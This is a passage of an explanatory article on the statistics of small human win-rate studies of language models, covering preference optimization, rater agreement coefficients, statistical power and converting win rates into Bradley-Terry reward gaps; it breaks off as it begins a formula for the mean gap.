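# Statistical power and rater agreement in small human win-rate studies of language models

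## What a human win-rate study is and why it is run

A human win-rate study compares two language models by asking people which model's output is better. Both models answer the same prompts, and a person sees the two answers to each prompt side by side and picks one. The researchers then report the win rate, which is the share of verdicts that favour a given model. Many such studies are small, with a few dozen volunteers and a few hundred verdicts. Researchers often run them after a stage of training called preference optimization to find out whether it improved the model.

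### What preference optimization tries to raise

A language model first learns to predict likely text. Preference optimization then trains it on people's judgments of quality, helpfulness or safety, usually choices between two outputs. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) contrasts training on this explicit preference signal with training on likelihood alone.

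The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate good examples of the task. The SFT model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these marks to give preferred answers higher scores. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, which skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses a single classification loss to raise the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods produce a preference-optimized model.

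Both routes assume that something lies behind the raters' choices: a reward, one number for each answer to each prompt, which is higher when the answer is better. This is the true reward, the quantity that training is meant to raise. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

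where $r(y_1)$ and $r(y_2)$ are the true rewards of two answers to one prompt. Equal rewards give each answer a 50 percent chance. A lead of one unit gives the better answer a chance of 73 percent (arithmetic: 2.718 / 3.718).

Nobody can observe the reward $r$. People choose between answers, and the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Even unlimited verdicts would therefore determine the gaps between answers to a prompt but not the level of their rewards. The reward model in RLHF scores each answer, but the score is an estimate from a finite set of verdicts. It is accurate only near the text the reward model was trained on, which is partly why training penalizes the language model for drifting. Training also pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so a high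 score afterwards is weak evidence of a better answer. DPO offers even less to check against, because its implicit reward is a function of the language model's own probabilities.

In one experiment in the DPO paper, the task was to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a trained sentiment classifier stood in for the true reward. The researchers could therefore score every output and plot the reward each method achieved. They had no comparable reward function for summaries and chat answers, so they used win rates instead.

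Researchers use human judges for open-ended tasks because automatic measures do badly on them. Rafailov and colleagues note that ROUGE, a score based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary, can correlate poorly with human preferences. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the same reason for the wide use of human preference studies, and adds that these studies are expensive, slow and often inconclusive. Researchers keep them small because of the expense.

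### One study from start to finish

The human study in the 2023 DPO paper is a good example. Its models are small by later standards (about 6 billion parameters), but the procedure has hardly changed since.

A human win-rate study begins with a set of prompts. Rafailov and colleagues had trained their models to summarize Reddit posts, and they drew comparisons at random from the results of that experiment, each consisting of one prompt and one output from each of two models. The random draw matters because a win rate describes only the kind of prompt that went into it. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), which compared two ways of writing instructions for a model, instead based its small human check on 20 examples where a model judge (a language model used to rate or compare outputs) had already given the two outputs different scores. The human raters agreed with the judge 87 percent of the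 time on average, but that figure covers only cases where the judge's scores differed.

Next the models generate their outputs. The DPO study compared three systems with one common opponent, PPO at temperature 0, which was PPO's best setting. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. The three systems were DPO at temperature 0.25, the SFT model at 0.25 and PPO at 1.0. The researchers wanted a range of quality, and expected DPO to be the best, SFT to be in the middle and PPO at 1.0 to be the worst.

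The study's raters were 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors with a STEM background, mainly in computer science. Each judged 25 comparisons, for a total of 625 judgments. The researchers assigned two people to each of 150 DPO comparisons and each of 100 high-temperature PPO comparisons, and one person to each of 125 SFT comparisons. The analysis excluded one volunteer who finished late, which left 275 DPO judgments instead of 300 and a single rater for 25 of the 150 DPO comparisons.

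Each volunteer read a post and two summaries, labelled A and B, and chose the summary that better covered the post's most important points. Volunteers could also answer "I can't tell", but were asked to do so rarely, if at all.

The two outputs should appear in random order, and raters should not know which model wrote which. A rater may favor whichever output comes first, so if the new model's output always came first, that habit would count as a preference for the model. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, the ten volunteers saw anonymized outputs randomly assigned to left and right. Rafailov and colleagues report randomizing the order of the outputs when GPT-4 compared them, but don't mention the order in their human survey.

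A win-rate study needs a rule for handling ties, and the choice of rule can change the result. Suppose 100 judgments split into 50 for the new model, 30 for the old one and 20 ties. The new model's win rate is 62.5 percent if ties are dropped (50/80), 60 percent if each tie counts as half a win (60/100), and 50 percent if ties count as non-wins (50/100). The DPO study dropped ties, which made little difference because they were only about 1 percent of judgments. Its counts fell from 275, 125 and 200 to 272, 122 and 199, a loss of 7 judgments in 600. Lee also drops ties and calls this a best-case analysis, since a tie doesn't show which model is better and including ties can only dilute the evidence in each judgment.

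The win rate is the number of judgments favoring one model divided by the total number counted, and the margin is the win rate minus one half.

### What the DPO study reported

The researchers said they ran the study to test GPT-4 as a judge. They had used it for their main summarization results, in which DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time and PPO's about 57 percent. They had GPT-4 judge the same comparisons as the volunteers, using two prompts. The simple prompt used the survey's question. The concise prompt added a request for a summary without unimportant or irrelevant details, because under the simple prompt GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

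In the results below, each column compares one method with PPO at temperature 0. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons in which two judges, human or machine, chose the same summary.

| | DPO (temp. 0.25) | SFT (temp. 0.25) | PPO (temp. 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments counted | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Human win rate, % | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-4 win rate, simple prompt, % | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| GPT-4 win rate, concise prompt, % | 54 | 32 | 12 |
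| Human–human agreement, % | 65 | – | 87 |
| GPT-4–human agreement, simple prompt, % | 70 | 77 | 86 |
| GPT-4–human agreement, concise prompt, % | 67 | 79 | 85 |

The first row of the original table is labeled "N respondents", but the 272 there counts judgments, not people. The judgments in that row came from 24 people. The SFT column has no human–human agreement figure because only one person saw each of those comparisons, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of raters.

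From these numbers, Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and is therefore a reasonable proxy for human evaluation. They judged the concise prompt's win rates closer to the human ones overall and used that prompt for their main results. The paper also cites the 58 percent win rate from the same 272 judgments as a head-to-head win for DPO over PPO. A later section covers how well 272 judgments support these claims.

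The table gives some reason for caution about using GPT-4 as a proxy for human raters. GPT-4 preferred DPO to PPO in 47 percent of comparisons with one prompt and 54 percent with another, so the wording of the prompt changed which method won. Even with the better prompt, the win rate GPT-4 gave the SFT model was 11 points lower than the one the volunteers gave it.

In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) tested small models that write style rules for a larger one, and checked GPT-4o's verdicts with a human study. That study matches the 2023 one in most of its steps and some of its phrasing, though they do not credit the earlier study when describing theirs. They recruited 50 volunteers, sampled 200 comparisons for some match-ups and 100 for others, dropped the missing judgments (under 1 percent), and computed raw agreement first between people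 and then between each person and GPT-4o. Unlike in the 2023 study, every rater received the items in the same order, which they describe as a guard against bias. Their method's human win rates ranged from 52.0 percent, against a variant of the same method, to 92.2 percent, against ordinary fine-tuning.

By 2026, the usual practice was to have a model judge the win rates and have people check the judge. Karouzos and colleagues took all their win rates from GPT-5-nano, citing the 2023 DPO paper for the practice, and used human raters only to check 60 pairs of answers in each of two subject areas. Five volunteers rated the pairs, three per area, with the order randomized and ties allowed. The judge agreed with individual raters 62 to 80 percent of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 69 percent of the time in one area and 77 percent in the other. Karouzos and colleagues drew the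 same conclusion as the DPO paper.

### Intervals, significance and power

A win rate comes from a limited number of judgments, and chance alone will push it above or below one half. Lee treats a preference study as a test of whether $p$, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the new model, differs from 0.5. If it does not, each judgment is the toss of a fair coin, so the basic ideas can be had from coins. (Real judgments are less tidy than tosses, since two people may judge the same pair of outputs and one person judges many. That usually makes them worth less.)

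If a coin lands heads on 55 of 100 tosses, that is no reason to suspect it is biased, because a fair coin gives a result at least that far from an even split, in either direction, about 37% of the time. If it lands heads on 550 of 1,000 tosses, the share of heads is the same, but a fair coin gives a result at least that uneven less than 0.2% of the time. These probabilities, and the counts and powers below, are calculated from the binomial distribution.

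The significance level is the risk of a false alarm that a researcher accepts in advance, usually 5 percent. At that level, a researcher can call a coin biased after 100 tosses only if at least 61 or at most 39 land heads. With 1,000 tosses, the limits are 532 and 468.

A confidence interval gives the range of true shares that fit the data reasonably well. A common approximation for the 95 percent interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / tosses). For 55 heads in 100 tosses, this gives 45 to 65 percent, which includes one half. For 550 heads in 1,000, it gives 52 to 58 percent, which does not. The 95 percent means that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share, not that one particular interval has a 95 percent chance of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results,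 and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read statistics, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate that certainty.

Power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. If a coin lands heads 55 percent of the time, a test at the 5 percent level with 1,000 tosses detects the bias in about 88 percent of attempts, above the 80 percent that researchers usually aim for. With 100 tosses, it detects the bias in about 14 percent, so most attempts are inconclusive even though the coin is biased. This is why Lee warns against reading an inconclusive preference study as evidence that two models are equally good.

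## Measuring how often raters agree, and what that limits

The coin arithmetic counts every verdict as equally good evidence, but the more often raters disagree, the less evidence each verdict provides. In the DPO study, pairs of volunteers disagreed on about a third of the comparisons between DPO and PPO.

### Raw agreement and agreement by chance

The agreement rate, A, is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same verdict. With three or more raters per comparison, researchers usually average A over every pair. Two raters who choose at random between two outputs still agree half the time, and with a third option, such as a tie, they agree a third of the time.

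Several coefficients rescale A so that chance agreement counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. They share one formula,

$$\kappa = \frac{A - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_e$ is the agreement to expect from chance alone. They differ in how they estimate $P_e$. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, uses each rater's own habits. If one picks the new model 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, chance would make both pick it 48 percent of the time and both reject it 8 percent, so $P_e$ is 56 percent. Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters and pools their verdicts into one set of shares, which it squares and adds. Gwet's coefficient (AC1) also pools the verdicts, but it assumes that raters guess less when one answer dominates. With two options it sets $P_e$ at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the new model's pooled share.

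In the table below, two raters judge 100 comparisons and agree on 70 of them in every row (arithmetic).

| Verdicts | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: both choose the new model on 35, both the old on 35, 15 splits each way | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lopsided: both choose the new model on 65, both the old on 5, 15 splits each way | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
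| Different habits: both choose the new model on 35, both the old on 35, rater 1 alone chooses the new one on the other 30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With balanced verdicts, all three coefficients equal 2A − 1. With lopsided verdicts, both kappas drop almost to zero, because two raters who each pick the new model 80 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of comparisons by chance. Gwet's coefficient rises instead. Cohen's kappa rises when one rater favors the new model more than the other does, because they would then agree less often by chance.

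In preference data, kappa also depends on whether the researcher records each verdict by position (left or right) or by model (new or old). If both raters see the outputs in the same random order, left and right win about equally often, whichever model is better, and kappa is close to 2A − 1. If the researcher records the model instead, kappa falls when one model wins most of the comparisons. In the DPO study's comparisons of high-temperature PPO, raters agreed 87 percent of the time and the win rate was 17 percent. Kappa is then about 0.74 for verdicts recorded by position and 0.54 for verdicts recorded by model, where Gwet's coefficient is 0.82. These values are calculated from the two percentages, assuming that the comparisons with two raters had the same win rate as the rest.

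Published studies show the same spread on a smaller scale. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) asked 203 travel experts to compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair. Raw agreement was 71.7 percent, Cohen's kappa was 0.54 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.50. Solving for chance agreement gives 38 percent for Cohen's kappa and 43 percent for Fleiss'. A reader of a win-rate study learns more from raw agreement and the number of comparisons with at least two raters than from a kappa when the study doesn't say how it coded the ratings.

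### Published rates

The oldest agreement figures in this line of work are much better than they look, because labelers picked the best of four outputs rather than the better of two. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) found that an author and a hired labeler made the same choice 44 ± 5 percent of the time when judging the sentiment of text and 38 ± 5 percent when judging summaries of Reddit posts. Chance agreement would be 25 percent with four outputs, compared with 50 percent with two.

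Two-way comparisons soon became the norm. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) measured agreement among themselves and with the labelers they had trained to compare summaries. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to produce training data and judge outputs, and a separate group who produced no training data. To make the training data, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking yields many pairs.

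More recent figures come from quite different raters. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four verdicts on each pair of answers from a group of 16 online workers who had passed a screening test. It reports a leave-one-out agreement rate, which compares each rater's verdict with those of the other raters. The table lists these studies alongside the ones from the previous section.

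| Study | Raters and material | Agreement, % |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | The researchers themselves, on summaries | 73 ± 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who also produced training data, on answers to varied instructions | 72.6 ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who produced none, on the same kind of answers | 77.3 ± 1.3 |
| DPO study (2023) | Volunteers, on DPO against PPO | 65 |
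| DPO study (2023) | Volunteers, on high-temperature PPO against PPO | 87 |
| *HREF* | Screened online workers, on 11 kinds of task | 67.0 |
| Qu and colleagues | Travel experts, on itineraries | 71.7 |
| Karouzos and colleagues (2026) | Volunteers, on 60 pairs in each of two subject areas | 69 and 77 |

So agreement is still 65 to 75 percent in most comparisons, although the models have changed. Most of the itineraries that the travel experts compared came from GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are far stronger than the summarizers of 2020, but agreement was no higher. A likely reason is that researchers compare models of similar quality, however strong the models are overall.

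How often raters agree depends more on the gap between the outputs than on who the raters are. The DPO study's agreement rates of 65 and 87 percent came from the same volunteers. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 65 percent of the time on the hardest kind of pair and 80 percent on the easiest. In *HREF*, agreement ranged from 59.5 percent on one kind of task to 74.3 percent on another.

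Expertise and screening seem to affect agreement less. Travel professionals with at least two years' experience, working on destinations they knew, agreed about as often as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors. Among those contractors, the ones who had not taken the screening test agreed with one another slightly more often than the ones who had passed it. Some teams did not select for agreement. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judged their crowdworkers mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, because these were easy to assess.

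Shared rules can raise agreement substantially. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, employed 70 full-time crowdworkers to label exchanges as harmful or harmless. At first the workers and the researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer can count as harmless and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers traced this to overly simple criteria, and replacing them raised agreement in quality checks by about 15 percent. Over two months the agreement rate rose from between 60 and 70 percent to between 88 and 92 percent. Part of such a rise comes from settling what question the raters are answering. Raters with a detailed rulebook agree on how to apply it, so their win rate measures which model follows the rulebook better, and users may prefer a different model.

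An agreement rate from a small study is uncertain. Two people judged about 125 of the DPO comparisons, so the 65 percent agreement rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 57 to 73 percent (1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 125) = 0.084). Differences of a few points between the rows of the table are weak evidence that agreement differs.

### How often raters agree with themselves

Two people may disagree because they want different things or because one of them misread an answer. Asking the same person twice helps separate these causes, but few studies do it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about them and one without. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.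 They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of the 75 (68.0 percent).

People who had called an answer "much better" repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent). Those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent), not far from the 50 percent expected by chance. For this reason, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" verdicts. It is plausible that people repeat strong preferences more often, but with so few repeats the 15-point difference could be due to chance (its standard error works out to about 11 points). The 95 percent interval around the overall repeat rate of 68 percent runs from about 57 to 79 percent.

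The design also makes this figure hard to compare with the rates of agreement between people. Participants could answer "about the same", so someone who moved from a slight preference to a tie counted as inconsistent, which lowers the rate. Memory may raise it, since people who remember their earlier choice may repeat it. And because each participant judged answers to personal queries, no second rater judged the same pairs. Even so, participants agreed with their own verdicts from three days earlier about as often as different people agreed with each other in the table above.

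### The latent-truth model

A simple model turns an agreement rate into statements about accuracy. It assumes that one output in each comparison is better, that every rater picks it with the same probability $a$, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right, which has probability $a^2$, or when both are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)^2$. So

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

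Expanding this gives $2A - 1 = (2a - 1)^2$, and therefore

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The equation has a second solution, $1 - a$, because raters who are right with probability $1 - a$ agree as often as raters who are right with probability $a$. Taking the larger value assumes that raters are right more often than wrong, which agreement alone can't confirm.

Qu and colleagues use the version for any number of options, K, in which a rater who errs picks each wrong option equally often:

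$$A = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{K-1}$$

The experts could also answer that neither itinerary was good enough, so K is 3. With three options, 71.7 percent agreement gives an accuracy of 0.839. The two-option formula would give 0.829, so the third option barely changes the estimate here.

The next table gives values calculated from the two-option model for the usual range of rater agreement, including the expected win rate when the new model's output is truly better on 60 percent of prompts.

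| Agreement rate A | Single-rater accuracy a | Factor on the margin, √(2A − 1) | Win rate when the new model is better on 60% of prompts | Judgments needed, relative to perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 55.5% | 3.3 times |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 56.3% | 2.5 times |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 57.1% | 2.0 times |

If a judge, human or machine, picks the better output with probability $q$, and a single rater does so with probability $a$, their verdicts match with probability $qa + (1-q)(1-a)$. This is largest when $q = 1$, where it equals $a$. When raters agree with each other 70 percent of the time, $a$ is about 0.82, so a flawless judge would match individual human verdicts 82 percent of the time and appear to be wrong on the other 18 percent. A judge exactly as accurate as one rater would match 70 percent.

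Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted their labelers' preferences 72.4 percent of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with each other (72.6 percent). That level of agreement puts the ceiling at about 84 percent, and a match of 72.4 percent implies that the reward model picks the better answer about 83 percent of the time, about as often as a labeler does. This calculation assumes that the comparisons were equally hard in both measurements. GPT-4 matched volunteers on 67 to 70 percent of the DPO comparisons, which is between the volunteers' own agreement of 65 percent and their ceiling of 77 percent. A later section discusses whether that supports using GPT-4 as a judge.

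The ceiling applies to matches with one person's verdict. A majority vote contains less noise, so a good judge can match it more often. Qu and colleagues overlook this difference when they correct their automatic evaluator's score. The evaluator matched the experts on 60.3 percent of pairs, which they adjust to 68.9 percent agreement with the truth, or 82 percent of the human ceiling. Their formula is for a match with one expert, but they scored the evaluator against the majority vote of three. Under their own assumptions, that majority is right about 96 percent of the time, so the adjusted figure is about 62 percent ((0.603 − 0.019) / (0.962 − 0.019), where 0.019 is the chance that a wrong choice matches a wrong majority).

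**How high a win rate can go.** A model whose output is better on every prompt still wins only a share $a$ of the judgments, where $a$ is how often raters pick the better output. If raters agree with each other 70 percent of the time, that model's win rate is 82 percent.

The same reasoning can be used to check published numbers. Apart from sampling error, a win rate of $w$ is possible only if agreement is at least $w^2 + (1-w)^2$. High-temperature PPO's 17 percent win rate requires agreement of at least 72 percent, and the volunteers' agreement was well above that, at 87 percent. The 92.2 percent win rate that Shashidhar and colleagues reported against ordinary fine-tuning requires at least 86 percent. If a paper reports a win rate that high and 70 percent agreement on the same comparisons, one of the two numbers is wrong.

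**How much the margin shrinks.** Let the new model's output be better on a share $s$ of prompts. Its win rate is $sa + (1-s)(1-a)$, and subtracting one half gives a margin of

$$\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(2a - 1) = \left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{2A - 1}$$

Rater error therefore pulls every win rate towards one half. DPO won 58 percent of comparisons with PPO, a margin of 8 points, among volunteers who agreed 65 percent of the time. Dividing that margin by 0.55 gives about 15 points, so under this model of rater error DPO's summary was better for roughly 65 percent of the posts. The number of judgments needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse square of that margin (a later section gives the formula), so rater error multiplies the number by $1/(2A-1)$. When verdicts are balanced, kappa equals $2A-1$, so a study whose raters have a kappa of 0.40 needs two and a half times as many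 judgments as one whose raters never err.

These figures are all uncertain because A is. If the true agreement on the DPO comparisons was 57 percent instead of 65, the multiplier is about 7, and if it was 73 percent, the multiplier is 2.2.

### Testing the model

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labelers' choices raised agreement from 72 to 77 percent, which allows a rough test of the assumption that raters are equally accurate and err independently. Under that assumption, 72 percent agreement implies that each rater is right 83 percent of the time. A majority of three such raters is right 92 percent of the time and should match one further person 78 percent of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). If the study measured agreement against one person's verdict, the prediction is one point too high.

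Qu and colleagues offer a different check, which is weaker than it looks. They calculate from the estimated accuracy that all three experts should choose alike on about 59 percent of pairs, and the observed share was 59.0 percent. But with two options, whatever the reasons raters agree or disagree, the share of unanimous trios is always (3A − 1)/2, where A is the average rate at which two raters agree. A third option loosens this only slightly, so a close match was almost certain.

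The assumption that $a$ is the same for every comparison is the one most clearly at odds with the evidence. The DPO volunteers had an implied accuracy of 0.77 on the DPO comparisons and 0.93 on the high-temperature ones. Their accuracy was higher on the latter because the summaries differed more in quality, and under the Bradley-Terry model a larger reward gap gives the better output a larger share of the votes. So $a$ depends on both the raters and the comparisons, and a rate from one study can't be applied to another where the models are closer in quality.

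### When there may be no right answer

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary mentions her doubts about her bridal party and about trying on dresses, though she never quite says she has doubts about trying them on. The other mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, and it is hard to say which of the seven labelers, if any, made a mistake.

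Suppose no output is better in itself, and a share $p$ of people would prefer the new model's answer to a given prompt. Two people drawn at random agree on that prompt with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The latent-truth model has the same formula, but there $p$ is a rater's accuracy. The agreement rate $A$ is the average of this probability over prompts under either description, so it can't show which one is correct.

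The ceiling on matching people survives in a new form. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, works it out for labels of emotion in text. The best possible guess at the verdict of one randomly chosen person is whatever most people would say, so the highest achievable match is the average majority share, the size of the larger camp averaged over all items. Where that share lies depends on how the disagreement is spread, and A puts limits on both sides of it:

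- If every comparison divides people in the same proportion, the average majority share is $(1+\sqrt{2A-1})/2$, the same as $a$. At 70 percent agreement, everything splits 82 to 18.
- If people are unanimous about some comparisons and evenly divided on the others, the share falls to A itself. At 70 percent agreement, this means unanimity on 40 percent of comparisons and an even split on 60 percent.

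Every other pattern falls in between, because the square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number, and the average of a set of numbers never exceeds the square root of the average of their squares. The latent-truth ceiling is therefore the top of a range, here 70 to 82 percent. A judge can also match people more often than they match one another without being superhuman. Inoshita cites earlier simulations that reached the same conclusion about agreement and model performance.

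*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a study of assistants' behavior, used ratings instead of choices. It had 468 online workers score 900 answers, with about five scores per answer. Agreement on the alpha coefficient, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.58 between the o3 model and the workers' average score, and 0.32 between a single worker and the average of the others. The researchers read this as support for using the model as a judge, and when they inspected disagreements, they tended to agree with the model. But averaging smooths out individual quirks, so a judge that tracks the general opinion will predict the average better than most individuals do.

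The limit on win rates still applies. A model that most people prefer on every prompt wins only the average majority share of judgments, which is between 70 and 82 percent in the example. But the observed margin is no longer a shrunken version of a truer one. A 58 percent win rate then means that a random person shown a random prompt has a 58 percent chance of choosing DPO's summary. The study still has to be large enough to detect the margin its raters produce, but the researcher can't divide that margin by 0.55 and report the result as the real advantage.

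### Telling noise from taste

Few studies collect enough verdicts per item to estimate the average majority share directly. If three raters toss coins, the true share is 50 percent, but the observed share averages 75 percent because the larger camp is always two or three out of three (¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔). Inoshita's main dataset has an average of 3.4 annotators per item, and for a version with seven emotion categories the estimated share of unavoidable error ranges from 26 to 39 percent, depending on the statistical method. Having few raters does not bias the agreement rate in this way, since any two of the coin-tossers agree half the time on average.

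Four verdicts per comparison are enough to test whether disagreement is spread evenly across comparisons. At 70 percent agreement, the latent-truth model with a constant accuracy predicts that four raters split two against two on 13.5 percent of comparisons. If people are instead unanimous on 40 percent of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, which gives the same overall agreement, four raters would split two against two on 22.5 percent (arithmetic). *HREF* has four verdicts per pair, so it would allow this check. The check can't show why people are evenly divided on some comparisons. Those comparisons may be matters of taste, or the two outputs may be so alike that people guess.

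Asking raters to judge the same pair twice helps separate slips from differences in taste. If disagreement comes only from independent slips, people agree with their own earlier verdicts exactly as often as they agree with other people's. If it comes only from taste, they agree with themselves every time. The 68 percent self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to the first pattern, but the evidence is weak because the study had only ten people, allowed ties and had no second rater per pair. Stiennon and colleagues reached 95 percent agreement after discussing their comparisons, which also suggests that most of their initial disagreement did not come from fixed differences in taste. However, colleagues who wrote the instructions together may settle on one view more easily than strangers would.

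*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an individual annotator's disagreements are predictable. Three of 32 professional annotators judged each of 1,400 conversations from the data released by Bai and colleagues, and they could answer that neither reply was better. Individual labels departed from the consensus on 20 percent of items for harmlessness and 23 percent for helpfulness. Language models then saw examples of one annotator's past judgments and predicted new ones. On the items where the annotator departed from the consensus, the models predicted the annotator's label 37 percent of the time for harmlessness and 36 percent for helpfulness. A prediction based on the consensus would score zero on those items, as He and colleagues point out, but random guessing among three labels would score 33 percent, so these figures show little on their own.

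Their better evidence is a controlled comparison in which examples from the right annotator predicted that annotator's judgments more accurately than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. Individual differences exist, but they are small, and the predictions did no better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent label. The trait that carried over between the two tasks was how readily a person answered "neutral", with a correlation of 0.73 among the ten annotators who did both. These annotators may differ most reliably in their willingness to call a tie, which affects a win rate only through the rule for handling ties.

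Ouyang and colleagues' cross-validation is consistent with this. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6 percent accuracy, against 72.4 percent for the groups used in training, so most of what they learned from some people applied to others. All the labelers came through the same vendors and worked from the same instructions, so a wider population might differ more.

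He and colleagues say their study lacks a delayed repeat of the same judgments, which would give an empirical ceiling for predicting individuals. A small win-rate study could collect one cheaply. If ten raters judged the same 40 comparisons twice, a few days apart and with ties handled in the same way, the 800 judgments would show how often raters agree with each other and with themselves on the same material.

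## Turning a win rate into a difference in reward

Researchers use preference optimization to raise the true reward, but a human study gives them only a win rate. The Bradley-Terry model links the two. It puts the chance that a rater prefers one output to another at

$$P = \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

where $g$ is the reward gap, the true reward of the first output minus that of the second. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. This is the formula from the first section with top and bottom divided by $e^{r(y_1)}$. Solving it for the gap gives the log-odds:

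$$g = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

| Chance of preferring the new output | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 to 1 | 0.08 |
| 55% | 1.22 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 58% | 1.38 to 1 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 1.50 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 65% | 1.86 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 3.00 to 1 | 1.10 |

When the win rate is near one half, the difference in reward is about four times the win rate minus one half. At a win rate of 65 percent this gives 0.60, which is still close, but at higher win rates the rule increasingly underestimates the difference because the win rate rises more slowly as the difference grows.

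### When the gap differs between prompts

The table is exact for a single comparison that many people judge, but a study's win rate covers many comparisons. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) writes the win rate as an average over prompts and over the outputs each model might produce. Each combination of prompt and outputs has its own reward gap, and the log-odds of the average win rate is not the average of those gaps.

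If the reward gap between two models is 0 on one prompt and 4 on another, the mean gap is 2. The new model wins 50 percent of judgments on the first prompt and 98.2 percent on the second, so its average win rate is 74.1 percent. The log-odds of 74.1 percent is 1.05, only about half the mean gap, because a model that already wins 98 percent of the time has almost no room to win more.

The rate of agreement between volunteers in the DPO study shows that the gaps in reward varied. If every DPO summary had led its PPO rival by 0.32, each would have won 58 percent of the time, and two volunteers would have agreed on only 51 percent of comparisons (0.58² + 0.42²), but they agreed on 65 percent. Some of the variation between prompts is systematic. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) ranked models separately within groups of prompts that shared a language and a type of task. Far more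 of the resulting win probabilities were near 0 or 1 than when it grouped prompts at random.

To correct for this, suppose the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The win rate is then approximately

$$w \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Crooks (2007), in *Logistic approximation to the logistic-normal integral*, gives a short derivation that starts by replacing the logistic curve $\sigma(g)$ with $\Phi(g\sqrt{\pi/8})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The two curves are close and have the same slope at zero. Averaging the replacement over normally distributed gaps gives a flatter cumulative normal curve, and converting that back to a logistic curve gives the formula. The error is always below two percentage points. Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax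 mappings*, derived the same form differently, with 0.304 in place of $\pi/8$ (0.393). When he fitted the constant to simulated values, he got 0.368.

Turning the formula round gives the mean gap:

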